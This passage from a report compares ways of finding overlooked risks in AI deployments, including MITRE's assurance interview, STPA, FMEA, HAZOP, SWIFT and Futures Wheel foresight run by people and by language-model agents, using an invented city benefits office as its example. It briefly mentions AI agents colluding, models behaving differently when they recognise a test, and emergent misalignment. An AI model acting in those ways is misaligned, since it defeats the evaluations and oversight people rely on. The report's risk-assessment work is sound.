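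The first phase, UNDERSTAND, starts from a form called the Use Case Description, which the interviewers have partly filled in from the emails and documents. They complete it by asking about:

- the problem the system should solve;
- the sector, from a list of 16 options, and the stage of development;
- the type of application and the type of algorithm;
- the workflow, in three to six steps;
- the points where people take part in that workflow or depend on it;
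- the effects the team expects if everything goes right.

The completed form is the output of this phase.

In the invented office, the project lead says the aim is to decide applications faster without making more mistakes. The workflow has four steps, from reading the application to the caseworker's approval. It involves the applicants, who answer the agent's letters, and the caseworkers. If everything goes right, the backlog will be gone by spring.

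This description is accurate, but it leaves out the housing association. The association's clerks take no part in the workflow as the lead describes it, so the lead does not mention them when asked about people. The interviewers get both the documents and the answers from the project, so they will usually adopt the project's own idea of where the system ends. They could correct for this by also asking who has to do something when the agent sends a letter.

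### Recording the team's own concerns

In the second phase, IDENTIFY, the interviewers use the completed form to ask better questions about what already worries the team. They ask for its main assurance needs and the reason for each. They ask which concerns the team has already dealt with, and how, because an old problem may return or turn up in another team's project. Then they ask what might go wrong after deployment as more people use the system or the world changes, even if the system works as intended. Last, they ask if there is anything else the team wants to raise. The output is an unstructured list of needs, each with a justification.

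The interviewers also record where each concern came from. Ward and colleagues distinguish seven sources: direct observation, review of an earlier incident, inference from experience, policy, a higher authority, common practice, and other people's research. If a later assessor finds that every concern on a list comes from policy, authority or common practice, there is a good chance that nobody has compared the list with the actual system.

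The invented project lead is most concerned about wrong eligibility drafts. This concern comes from direct observation, since about 3% of the drafts in the pilot were wrong. The lead also mentions leaks of personal data, which the team considers resolved because it has restricted access to the files.

The question about what happens after deployment is probably the protocol's best chance of finding the late letters, which the agent causes while working as intended. An interviewer who challenges the team's assumptions, as the guidance advises, might ask who will answer several hundred requests a week, but a less curious one might accept an answer about server capacity.

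It helps that the team has not yet seen the map, because people who have just read a list of 66 needs are likely to describe their worries in its terms and may leave out those that don't fit.

### Placing the concerns on the map

In the third phase, DISCOVER, the interviewers introduce the map. They start with the team's list, the map, its glossary and, if possible, a few similar past cases.

The interviewers first explain the 11 categories and help the team match each of its concerns to at least one specific need. For example, wrong eligibility drafts go under "Accurate", in the Effective category. This gives everyone a shared vocabulary, but it can also hide needs that aren't on the map. If the lead had mentioned that applicants confide in the agent about debts and violent partners, the nearest entry would have been "Protect Data". The team might then have encrypted the letters and overlooked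 the more urgent problem, which is that no human reads them. Ward and colleagues tell interviewers to record needs that the map doesn't capture, for use when MITRE revises it, but this advice is in a footnote, while the instruction to match every concern is in the main text.

After the similar cases, the interviewers go through the categories one at a time and ask whether the team has concerns about any need it has not yet discussed. If the answer is no, they still ask whether any of those needs is relevant to the project before moving on. If the team picks a need that occurs in several categories, they look at every version of it. They finish by asking, "Are there any other assurance needs not covered by the AIA Landscape?" This produces an updated list to be ranked in a fourth phase.

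In the invented office, the interviewer reaches Human-Empowered towards the end. One of its needs is "Support Human Judgment", which the glossary defines as people being "engaged in an AI's decision process(es)", especially during operations. The project lead remembers the two caseworkers who said they no longer open the files. Their remark looks more serious under this heading than it did during the pilot, because the caseworker's approval is the office's main protection against wrong drafts. The interviewer adds a second risk to the list, that caseworkers approve drafts without reading them, and notes that it is connected to the first.

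The lead could easily have read the definition and answered, correctly, that a caseworker approves every decision. A person who clicks "approve" 200 times a day is arguably engaged in the decision process. The entry on the map is enough to raise the subject, but the team finds the risk only if somebody asks how long an approval takes or how often caseworkers change a draft. Those questions aren't in the protocol, so the interviewer has to think of them.

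### Similar past cases

Before going through the remaining categories, the interviewers show the team past cases similar to its project, with the assurance needs that mattered most in each. They show no more than three, to avoid overloading people. For each case, they explain why it seems similar and ask how relevant its needs are. Ward and colleagues point out that differences can be as useful as similarities, because they may reveal what is unusual about the team's project.

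The cases are supposed to come from a repository of completed interviews, which was still "a future effort" when MITRE published the protocol in October 2024. It would grow as organisations completed the interview and agreed to share the results. Ward and colleagues describe four ways to search it. While the repository holds fewer than about 25 cases, interviewers could skim them by hand or match them by sector, application area and type of algorithm. With more cases, they could use a language model or statistical methods that compare the wording of descriptions.

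Matching by category may miss the most useful case. MITRE's (2024) slides about the lab summarise an assessment of systems that check identity documents at places such as airports. One risk was that people's expectations would not match the reliability of the automated check, so that they would either hardly use it or rely on it too much. This is very close to the benefits office's problem with unread drafts, although the sectors are different and one system analyses images while the other works mostly with text. In both cases, a person may trust a machine's judgment too much. The protocol's form records that risk in a free-text field, so a search by sector and application area would not find the connection, though an interviewer skimming by hand might see it.

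Robbins and colleagues describe a second source of precedents that MITRE planned, a searchable knowledge base that points to earlier investigations, metrics, datasets and tools. MITRE also intended to add anonymised incident reports to it. In one of Robbins and colleagues' pilot studies, some of the problems arose because the system's design made poor use of specialist knowledge, which limited the validity of its outputs. They give this as an example of a concern that is unlikely to match any metric or approach in such a database.

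An organisation without access to MITRE's cases can still use published AI incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a tool that gives assessors incidents, scenarios and possible mitigations for the product they are assessing. Study participants drew diagrams of their approach before and after using the tool, and rated both versions of their plan on 11 dimensions, including novelty and completeness. These ratings are reasonable evidence of whether participants felt that precedents improved their plans, but much weaker evidence of whether any added risks were real, because participants rated their own plans.

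### New to the team and new to the field

An unknown known is something a team has overlooked but someone else in the field has already described. Most of what a team learns from the map is of this kind, because MITRE built the map from published frameworks.

The unread drafts are a typical example. MITRE adapted its definition of "Support Human Judgment" from ethics documents that the US intelligence community published in 2020, so the risk was already known. The benefits office still needs to know that its caseworkers may have stopped checking, whether or not the risk is new. A city project probably misses many more known risks than unknown ones, and an interview is worth the small effort if it finds even a few of the known ones.

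The limitation is more serious for a company that develops frontier models. None of the 66 needs is specifically about AI agents that collude, or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. "Reduce Harm" includes both, because it covers "unintended harms of all types", but such a broad heading is unlikely to make anyone think of a particular danger. The map could not have included emergent misalignment as a known effect, because researchers first reported it in 2025.

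Updating the map would help with these examples, and Ward and colleagues plan to add newer frameworks in future versions. The map would still lag behind new risks, because someone has to discover a risk and get it into a framework before MITRE can add that framework.

Anything new to the field has to come from the people in the interview. They can raise it when asked about life after deployment, and again at the end when asked whether the map lacks anything. By then, though, the team has spent a long time thinking in the map's categories, and "no" is the easiest answer. Interviewers could improve their chances of hearing something new by saving the last question for the next sitting and asking the team to bring one example of something odd the system has done.

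### Who answers the questions

The protocol uses "Stakeholder", with a capital S, to mean the person who brings a concern to the lab and is its direct customer. For the benefits office, that would be the project lead. The interviewers don't have to speak to a caseworker, an applicant or a landlord. In the ranking phase, towards the end, they ask the Stakeholder to consider whether end users might have different concerns, but the lead then has to guess what a caseworker would say.

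The choice of whom to interview could easily decide what the interview finds. A caseworker might mention the unopened files within ten minutes, without any map. A tenant whose rent support stopped because of a late letter could point the interviewers directly to the housing association. The map includes a "Participatory" need, which covers involving affected communities, so the interview may prompt the lead to talk to tenants later. But the lead could also decide that this need isn't a concern.

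Researchers, too, often interview only the people who build a system. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who had built AI agents for users. The developers rated how relevant a set of known agent risks was to their own products. This method suits the study's purpose, which was to learn what developers notice, but a developer's low rating would be poor evidence that users needn't worry about a risk.

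*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader method. It starts with a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, and has separate interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The assessors come from outside the project and also examine data, models and test results, so they can check what people tell them. In the invented office, they could compare the lead's statement that caseworkers approve every decision with a log of how long each approval took.

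More interviews take more work, and the answers will conflict. In MITRE's pilots, Robbins and colleagues found that stakeholders, developers and AI experts could have different priorities and use different terms, and that the work required extensive communication among them. For a small office, also interviewing one caseworker and one person from a tenants' advice service would probably be more useful than making the map longer.

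### Trials and later versions

MITRE does not seem to have published a trial of the protocol itself, or a later version. The protocol's version number is 1.0 on the cover but 1.1 in the text. MITRE's web page on AI assurance now lists two tools from the lab, a software test platform and a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and mentions neither the protocol nor the map. MITRE may still use them, but there is little public reason to expect a new edition soon.

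The closest evidence comes from five pilots of MITRE's wider assurance process, which uses the protocol as its first step. The pilots covered a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, a microscope with AI-generated overlays, a hospital robot and a biometric system. Robbins and colleagues concluded that the report from the first step is useful even if the organisation stops there, because people can deal with problems early.

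They describe the robot in the most detail. It finds a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team recognised early that patients and clinicians had to accept the robot, so wasting their time was also a risk, one that a conventional safety review might have left out. The robot's two main hazards were identifying the wrong patient and getting lost. After redesigning it to address both, the team repeated the process and identified 58 risks relevant to the completed system.

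There is nothing to compare the 58 risks with, so the number does not show that the search was thorough. Robbins and colleagues do not say how many of the risks came from interviews or from the map, or how many the engineers would have listed anyway. A robotics team would probably think of both main hazards unaided, so the attention to acceptance and wasted time is better evidence for the approach.

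Kim and colleagues published an early test of their method. They applied it to a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They report early evidence that it is usable in different organisations and effective at identifying issues particular to a system. The test is fairly relevant to a benefits office because it included the housing tool. But the researchers applied the method themselves and did not compare it with a simpler one. They say it needs further evidence, especially from large and long-term studies.

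A fair test of MITRE's map would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give several teams the same system description and the same amount of time with an interviewer, but use the map with only half of them. Independent experts who didn't know which teams had used it could then judge which of the risks the teams found were real, and which were missing from the system's existing register. If the teams without the map did about as well, most of the value would come from an afternoon with an attentive interviewer, which the benefits office could arrange without MITRE's materials.

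## Structured hazard analysis of the whole system

Safety engineers usually start from a description of the system, such as a diagram, a procedure or a parts list, whereas an interview depends on what a team can remember or imagine. They ask the same few questions about every item and write down each answer that could lead to harm. Because the questions are about the system rather than past accidents, analysts can find risks that nobody has listed before. But they need an accurate description, and they will probably miss whatever it leaves out.

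### Guidewords and component failures

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for ways a system could deviate from its design. The team combines each step in the design with guidewords such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". In the invented benefits office, one step is that the agent asks an applicant for a missing document. The guidewords lead the team to consider that the agent might not ask, might ask more times than necessary, might ask late, or might ask someone other than the applicant. For each deviation, the team works out what could cause it and what would follow. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical team as five or six analysts from different disciplines, plus a leader.

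The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar to HAZOP but quicker. The team brainstorms from prompts, usually about whole steps of a process instead of fine details. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used it at a clinic for patients on blood thinners. For the step of obtaining the list of patients, the facilitators asked what would happen if nobody did it, then traced the consequences.

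Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. The analyst writes down how each component could fail and why, then traces the effect level by level up to the whole system. The analyst also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. In the benefits office, the part of the agent that reads handwriting might misread a rent of £700 as £100, which would make the draft decision wrong.

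FMEA suits that kind of error well. It is less suited to harm that occurs while every part does its job, as with the housing association's late letters. An analyst could list "two clerks fall behind" as a failure, but only after deciding that the clerks, who work in somebody else's building, are part of the system.

### Losses, control and causes in STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, is designed for harm of this kind. Its basic idea is that accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, a correct instruction comes at the wrong moment, or two people each believe the other is checking. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps, which the invented office could follow.

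The analysts start by listing possible losses of things that stakeholders value. In the office's case, an eligible household might go without support, private information might reach the wrong person, or the city might pay out money it doesn't owe. The analysts then name the hazards. STPA defines a hazard slightly more narrowly than this report has so far, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst plausible conditions around it. One hazard is that the office closes a valid claim without deciding it.

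At this stage, the analysts also draw the system boundary, which should include the parts that the system's designers can influence. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a roofing company, which can fence the roof it is repairing but not the neighbour's.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues control actions, such as instructions or limits, and receives feedback about their effects. The invented office has four controllers:

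- The head of the office sets the rules and deadlines, and receives a monthly count of the backlog.
- Caseworkers approve or change the agent's drafts. They see each draft and, if they open it, the file.
- The agent sends document requests to applicants. It sees their replies after the post room has scanned them.
- The claims software closes an application if the agent has asked for a document twice and logs no reply within 14 days of the second request.

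Each controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. An accident can happen because that picture is wrong and no feedback corrects it, as when Anthropic believed that its test environment had no internet access.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be harmful. The table shows these ways for the agent's document request.

| The request is harmful when the agent... | Situation in the invented office | Result |
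|---|---|---|
| does not send it | Proof of rent is missing and the agent overlooks the gap | The office refuses a claim over a document it never asked for |
| sends it | The document is already in the office | The applicant ignores the duplicate and the claim lapses |
| sends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Two days remain before the deadline | The applicant cannot reply in time |
| stops too soon or continues too long | Reminders stop while the applicant is in hospital | The deadline passes unnoticed |

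A single letter has no duration, so the last row applies to the series of reminders. Not every control action has a harmful version in all four rows, so analysts leave some cells empty. With a dozen control actions, the team has 48 cells to consider.

The analysts write each entry in a fixed form that names the controller, the action, whether the controller takes it, the situation, and the hazard. The second row becomes "The agent sends a document request when the document is already in the office, which can lead the office to close a valid claim without deciding it."

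In the last step, the analysts look for causes by following the loop around the diagram. Suppose the applicant sent the proof of rent with a covering letter. The post room's procedure is to scan anything with a covering letter into the correspondence folder. The agent looks in the evidence folder, finds nothing and asks again. The applicant assumes that the second request crossed with the reply in the post, and does nothing. Fourteen days later, the software closes the claim. No caseworker sees this, because caseworkers approve decisions and the office has not made one, and the head of the office sees only that the backlog has shrunk.

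The office can now add valid claims lapsing after a repeated document request to its list of risks, which already includes wrong eligibility drafts and unread approvals. To address the causes, the agent could check both folders, the second letter could state which documents the office already has, and a caseworker could look at a file before the software closes it.

A HAZOP team could have found the same letter using the guideword "more". The control diagram is most useful afterwards for explaining why nobody would notice, because it shows that neither the caseworkers nor the head of the office receives any information about lapsed claims. An FMEA might have missed the risk, because the post room, the agent and the software all follow their instructions.

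### STPA on three AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tested how well these steps carry over to AI, using three systems that differ in the type of model and in the role people play.

- In the Netherlands, a linear regression model, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model, estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies. It alerts a doctor, who makes the decision.
- In Canada, researchers are developing an algorithm that learns by trial and error to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. No person approves each dose.
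- Artists use text-to-image models to sketch storyboards for videos.

The lead author carried out all three analyses. The information for the sepsis model came mainly from a meeting with the developers and a published paper. The insulin analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the storyboard analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Each analysis set three boundaries for its system, such as data collection, model development and use, and produced a control diagram for each boundary.

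The first step, defining the losses to prevent, needed the most change. STPA analysts traditionally consider deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment, which proved too narrow. The storyboard analysis included losses of creativity and diversity, and the insulin analysis included losses of the patient's comfort and autonomy. Under the resulting guideline, PHASE, analysts consult stakeholders and existing lists of harms to define the losses, then use the diagram to work out how those losses could occur.

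The control diagrams were harder to draw than those of ordinary machinery because an AI system's role can change with how people use it. The sepsis alert is just information if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls the doctor. Similarly, caseworkers at the benefits office control the agent's decisions on paper, but if they approve 200 drafts a day unread, the agent is deciding the claims. An analyst who copies the diagram from the office's procedures will then show control running in the wrong direction.

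The four ways an action can be harmful needed little adjustment. Some harmful actions were malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. Others came from poor design choices, misuse, or people failing to coordinate. For example, a company's safety analyst might not have time to review a dataset before launch, leaving the developers to set the image filter without proper safety requirements.

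Rismani and colleagues found a type of cause that traditional STPA does not usually consider. A model's abilities or uses can change through retraining, updates or wider adoption, and the safeguards may not keep up. If the supplier of the benefits agent released a version that could also phone applicants, the office would have a new control action and would need to go through the four possibilities again.

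They also describe a hazard that testing the model alone would miss. An audit might find the sepsis model acceptably accurate, but a doctor who misunderstands an alert, or trusts it too much, can still misdiagnose a baby. The analyst has to look at the alert and the doctor together to find this hazard.

The three cases are good evidence that a determined analyst can apply STPA to AI systems, but weaker evidence that the analyst will find more hazards than with another method. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, which helps remove implausible ones but does little to show what the analysis missed. The team had also compared FMEA with STPA on text-to-image models and judged STPA better at finding hazards that arise from the context of use. Because the team went on to build a guideline on STPA, that judgment needs an independent check. Mylius (2025),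 in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a frontier AI deployment and found that it can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss.

### Models without a fixed use

STPA is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, because an analyst can't draw a control structure without knowing who will use the model and for what. Rismani and colleagues ran into this problem with the image models. They drew the system boundary around making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard, because a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. People inside the narrower boundary have some control through the prompts they write, the safety filters and the decision to publish.

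This solution works for the storyboard, but it leaves every other use of the model unanalysed. The supplier of a general-purpose model can apply STPA to its own training and release process, and each customer can apply it to its own deployment. But the supplier won't know about the post room's covering letters, and the city won't know what the supplier changed in the last round of training.

The method also can't reveal what happens inside a model. An STPA analyst could have listed "the developer trains the model on flawed code" as a control action and considered all four possibilities without identifying emergent misalignment, the broad hostility that such training can cause.

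Analysts can also start from what a model is able to do, without fixing its use in advance. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, call their version aspect-oriented hazard analysis. It is part of a larger framework based on probabilistic risk assessment, a technique that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The assessor goes through four categories of "aspects":

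- capabilities, such as planning or pattern recognition;
- domain knowledge that could enable harm, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities or human psychology;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools, settings and surroundings through which the system can act;
- impact domains, the areas of life where harm occurs, from individuals to society and the biosphere.

Each category branches through several levels down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the upper levels to be comprehensive, but the hazards at the bottom are only examples, so assessors have to add those that fit their own system. They can get ideas from incident databases, experts or lists from other fields. For example, an assessor looking at an AI system's knowledge of psychology might take phishing, a known cybersecurity technique, and derive a version in which the system writes a deceptive message tailored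 to each victim.

The assessor examines the aspects in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor picks one aspect, holds the others fixed, and considers what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system. For example, the assessor might ask what level of reasoning ability would let the system manipulate people in sophisticated ways. The assessor also distinguishes harm caused by incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from harm caused by competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Finally, the assessor looks at combinations of aspects, because two may be dangerous only together.

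In the benefits office, an assessor could choose to examine the affordance of sending letters. Suppose the agent's abilities stay the same, but it can send any number of letters. Within one week, it could then write to every applicant whose file has a gap. This is a competence-based hazard because each letter is correct, so a team that looks only for the agent's errors would miss it.

Wisakanto and colleagues then have the assessor model the path from the hazard to the harm. The assessor works forwards from an aspect of the system and backwards from an area where harm might occur, and considers how the risk grows or changes on the way. Working forwards, the assessor finds that hundreds of requests send hundreds of tenants to the same housing association, whose clerks fall behind. Working backwards, the assessor starts with a household that lost its rent support because the office refused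 its claim over a late letter. The two paths meet at the housing association, where the clerks' backlog made the letter late. In the full framework, assessors also put rough probabilities on such paths.

The path is easy to trace for someone who already knows about the two clerks. An assessor who doesn't would have to decide that the landlord's workload, among perhaps dozens of possible consequences of sending many letters, is worth a phone call. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They say assessors of complex systems can rarely have both breadth and depth, and they choose breadth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems reasonable for a general-purpose model, but a city with a single agent and a known set of users would probably learn more from a detailed control diagram.

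### Comparing methods on the same system

Safety engineers and health researchers have directly compared several of the older methods. Potts and colleagues ran the comparison that is most informative about missed risks, testing SWIFT against HFMEA, the healthcare version of FMEA, at the blood-thinner clinic. Each method had its own team of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both teams worked in the same room on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT team had two hours and the HFMEA team had six, including lunch.

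The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the HFMEA team found 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT team's risks had a full match on the HFMEA team's list, and 11 had a partial match. Of the HFMEA team's risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT team's list and 14 had a partial match. The HFMEA team gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match in the SWIFT results, and seven had no match. Potts and colleagues also used the overlap to estimate how many risks both teams had missed.

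These figures depend on what counts as the same risk. Two researchers compared the lists separately and agreed only moderately, so they added the "partial" category and settled the remaining differences by discussion. But even if every partial match counted as full, each team would have missed more than half of the other's list.

The teams also missed some of the same problems. Both lists largely omitted communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, which earlier investigations at the clinic had identified as a key problem. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues blame the scope for much of this. The task diagram covered only what the clinic directly controlled, but the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations. The benefits office made the same mistake with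 the housing association. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams write down any concern that falls outside the scope and regularly review whether the scope should change.

The clinic's two lists came from different people as well as different methods, and the difference in people may explain much of the gap between the lists. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care. The groups mapped the process in similar ways but had only a small number of risks in common. A second team using the same method might therefore help an organisation as much as a second method would. Testing this would require several teams for each method, which none of these studies had.

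Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. One researcher did the FMEA and found 21 hazards. Another had already done the STPA and found 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, which were sometimes broader, so there were 30 distinct hazards. The researchers concluded that the two methods gave similar results, but each analysis missed at least a quarter of the 30 hazards. The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals, and the researchers attribute this to the method's fixed prompts. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

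Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods in an experiment with 21 students in Stuttgart. One was fault tree analysis (FTA), in which the analyst starts from a known accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students formed three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance. For each task they had two hours of training and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

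| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but it does not show what share of the real requirements the students found. The three percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of everything the groups reported. So they can't show how much the lists overlapped, and a group that split one requirement into three would have looked more thorough.

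STPA still did best on both measures. It also took longest, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe it as less efficient. But dividing the share of requirements by the time puts STPA slightly ahead of FMEA, at about 0.38% a minute against 0.35%, with FTA at 0.26%. FTA's low score is unsurprising, since analysts using it need to know the accident they are trying to explain. The comparison is based on nine group reports by students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis, so it is only modest evidence about professionals.

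These experiments compare lists only with other lists, but *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares one with actual events. Two hospital teams had used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 relevant ones. Thirteen described types of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine described doses that patients never received, the most common problem in the reports.

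Incident reports are themselves incomplete, but the problem that staff report most often should have been easy to think of. A prompt might also have prevented the omission. An STPA analyst considers what happens if a nurse does not give the dose, and a HAZOP team considers the same question when it applies the guideword "no". The teams could also have read the incident reports before they started, which would have taken less effort than learning a new method.

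### Time and the choice of analyst

The SWIFT workshop took two hours, and the student groups completed a simple STPA in about the same time. Analyzing a real system takes much longer. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Knowing about the defects they found earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A company of Google's size can easily spare that time, but a city benefits office may not be able to spare two engineers for even a week.

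The SWIFT team at the clinic found about 30 risks an hour, while the HFMEA team found about 13 per working hour. The comparison is a little unfair because the HFMEA team also rated its risks and decided which to investigate further. But it suggests that an office with one free afternoon should start with SWIFT. With more time, the office could run a second workshop with different people, who may find risks the first group missed.

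Even a structured method like STPA depends on the analyst's judgment, because the analyst chooses the losses, draws the boundary and decides which relationships count as control. Rismani and colleagues point out that an analyst can leave social factors out of the diagram as easily as include them. Some relationships are also hard to diagram, such as the one between two caseworkers who settle a difficult claim over lunch. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their results, which adds to the cost.

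The benefits office could save time by applying STPA only to the control actions that matter most. It might start with the software closing claims, because this can end a family's application without a caseworker looking at the file.

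## Tracing indirect consequences with people and language models

A control diagram can help the benefits office work out how a claim goes wrong after it arrives. It is much less useful for explaining why someone never sends a claim, because that person gets no letters, gives no feedback and has no file. To think about such people, the office can start with what the agent does, ask what effects that could have, and then ask what those effects could lead to. Planners call this kind of exercise foresight.

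### Drawing a Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel is one of the simplest foresight methods. Jerome Glenn invented it in 1971 as a graduate student in education, and it now appears in guides such as UNDP's *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, from the UN's development agency. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes the steps:

1. The group writes a change in the middle of a sheet of paper.
2. The leader asks what necessarily goes with it and writes each answer at the end of a short spoke. These direct consequences form the first ring.
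3. The leader tells the group to forget the item in the middle and to name the most likely consequences of each item in the first ring. The answers form the second ring.
4. The group continues outwards until it has a useful picture, often after three rings.

The group writes down both good and bad consequences. In another guide, *The Futures Wheel* (2015), Bengston treats the finished map as a basis for deciding how to promote the good ones.

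Suppose the invented office writes "The agent asks for every missing document" in the middle. Three of the chains might look like this.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants get more requests for proof, some for papers they have already sent | Some decide that the office doesn't believe them, or can't take another day off work to collect papers | They give up, and tell friends and relatives not to bother applying |
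| Caseworkers spend less time chasing documents | The office moves two of them to another team | Applicants who phone for help wait longer |
| Files are complete sooner | Decisions go out faster | More people hear that the office is quick, and apply |

The top row adds a fourth risk to the office's list, which is that eligible people stop applying after repeated automated demands for proof. The first three were wrong eligibility drafts, unread approvals and valid claims that lapse after a repeated request. The office could stop the duplicate requests by making the agent check both folders, but a letter that correctly asks for a fifth document can also put people off.

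The wheel can also reveal loops, in which a distant consequence feeds back into the original change. In Glenn's example, new highways bring more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more highways. In the office, fewer applications mean a smaller backlog. The head of the office sees this as a success and has the agent chase documents for other benefits too, so more people get the letters.

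The top and bottom rows contradict each other, since one ends with fewer applications and the other with more. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be useful. A wheel for the US National Security Agency included both "more control" and "less control", which raised an important question about how managers would react. The office has learned that it should watch the number of applications, which it might otherwise have considered outside its responsibility.

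Groups can fill in the wheel quickly and edit it afterwards, or discuss each item first and add it only if everyone finds it plausible. The second approach, known as the rule of unanimity, keeps out wild speculation, but it also lets the least informed member block an item. For example, a manager who has never claimed benefits might block one by insisting that anyone who really needs the money will apply. Keeping disputed items and marking them as disputed seems better for finding overlooked risks.

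Glenn acknowledges that a wheel is no better than the collective judgment of the people who draw it, gives little information about timing or probability, and can make a correlation look like a cause. For example, if applications do fall, the cause could be the letters or a new warehouse that is hiring.

### Six agents around the wheel

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) replaced workshop participants with six language-model agents, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents did not interact and differed only in their assigned attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the consequences in the last ring were risks.

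The researchers ran the wheel 30 times for each of four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical "death app" that would match people considering assisted dying with providers. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Language models then separated the risks from the benefits and removed duplicates, which left 27 unique risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. A run cost roughly seven cents and took about two minutes.

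For comparison, 42 laypeople and 42 domain experts, such as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot, each drew a wheel alone. Some of them could use AI to help. Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. Of these, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's. The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, whom they call "domain leaders" although four were doctoral students. These specialists rated risks too and pointed out what was missing.

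Each rater said whether a risk was systemic, meaning roughly that it could spread widely and significantly affect markets, public health, safety, rights or society. Raters also scored likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. They rated novelty by scoring, also from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with statements such as "I have not heard about it before". The table compares the agents with people who worked without AI, using the 290 experts' ratings.

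| Average rating (agents / people) | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Not heard of before | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |

The agents' risks were clearly more systemic, but not significantly newer to the raters. According to the study's abstract, the experts' risks were more likely than the agents'. These figures, which pool experts and laypeople, don't support that, and for the griefbot they show the opposite.

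The difference in systemic reach is also less impressive than it looks. The agents' instructions for the last ring defined a systemic consequence and told them to produce some, and the raters then judged the results against almost the same definition. Language models are good at following such instructions, so the scores partly measure how well the agents followed them. One of their griefbot risks was that "judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation", which would certainly be systemic if it happened. In the interviews, one specialist doubted that griefbots could plausibly cause a collapse of social cohesion, and another dismissed data breaches because they happen with any AI.

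The lists differ more in content than in the ratings:

- The agents mostly described trouble for institutions, such as courts, health services, regulators and international markets.
- Laypeople described what could happen to a person. One worried that children would lose friends who saw them playing with the AI more than with them.
- Domain experts often thought of failures close to their own work, for example that a death app would leave few doctors who still consider alternatives.
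- The seven specialists added 19 risks that they found missing, including electronic waste from discarded toys and a grey market in drugs for assisted dying.

One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. The agents had produced 27 representative risks for the toy, many about the future of whole education systems, but had not included this one. The benefits office has nearly the same problem with applicants who write to its agent about violent partners.

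### Networks of simulated stakeholders

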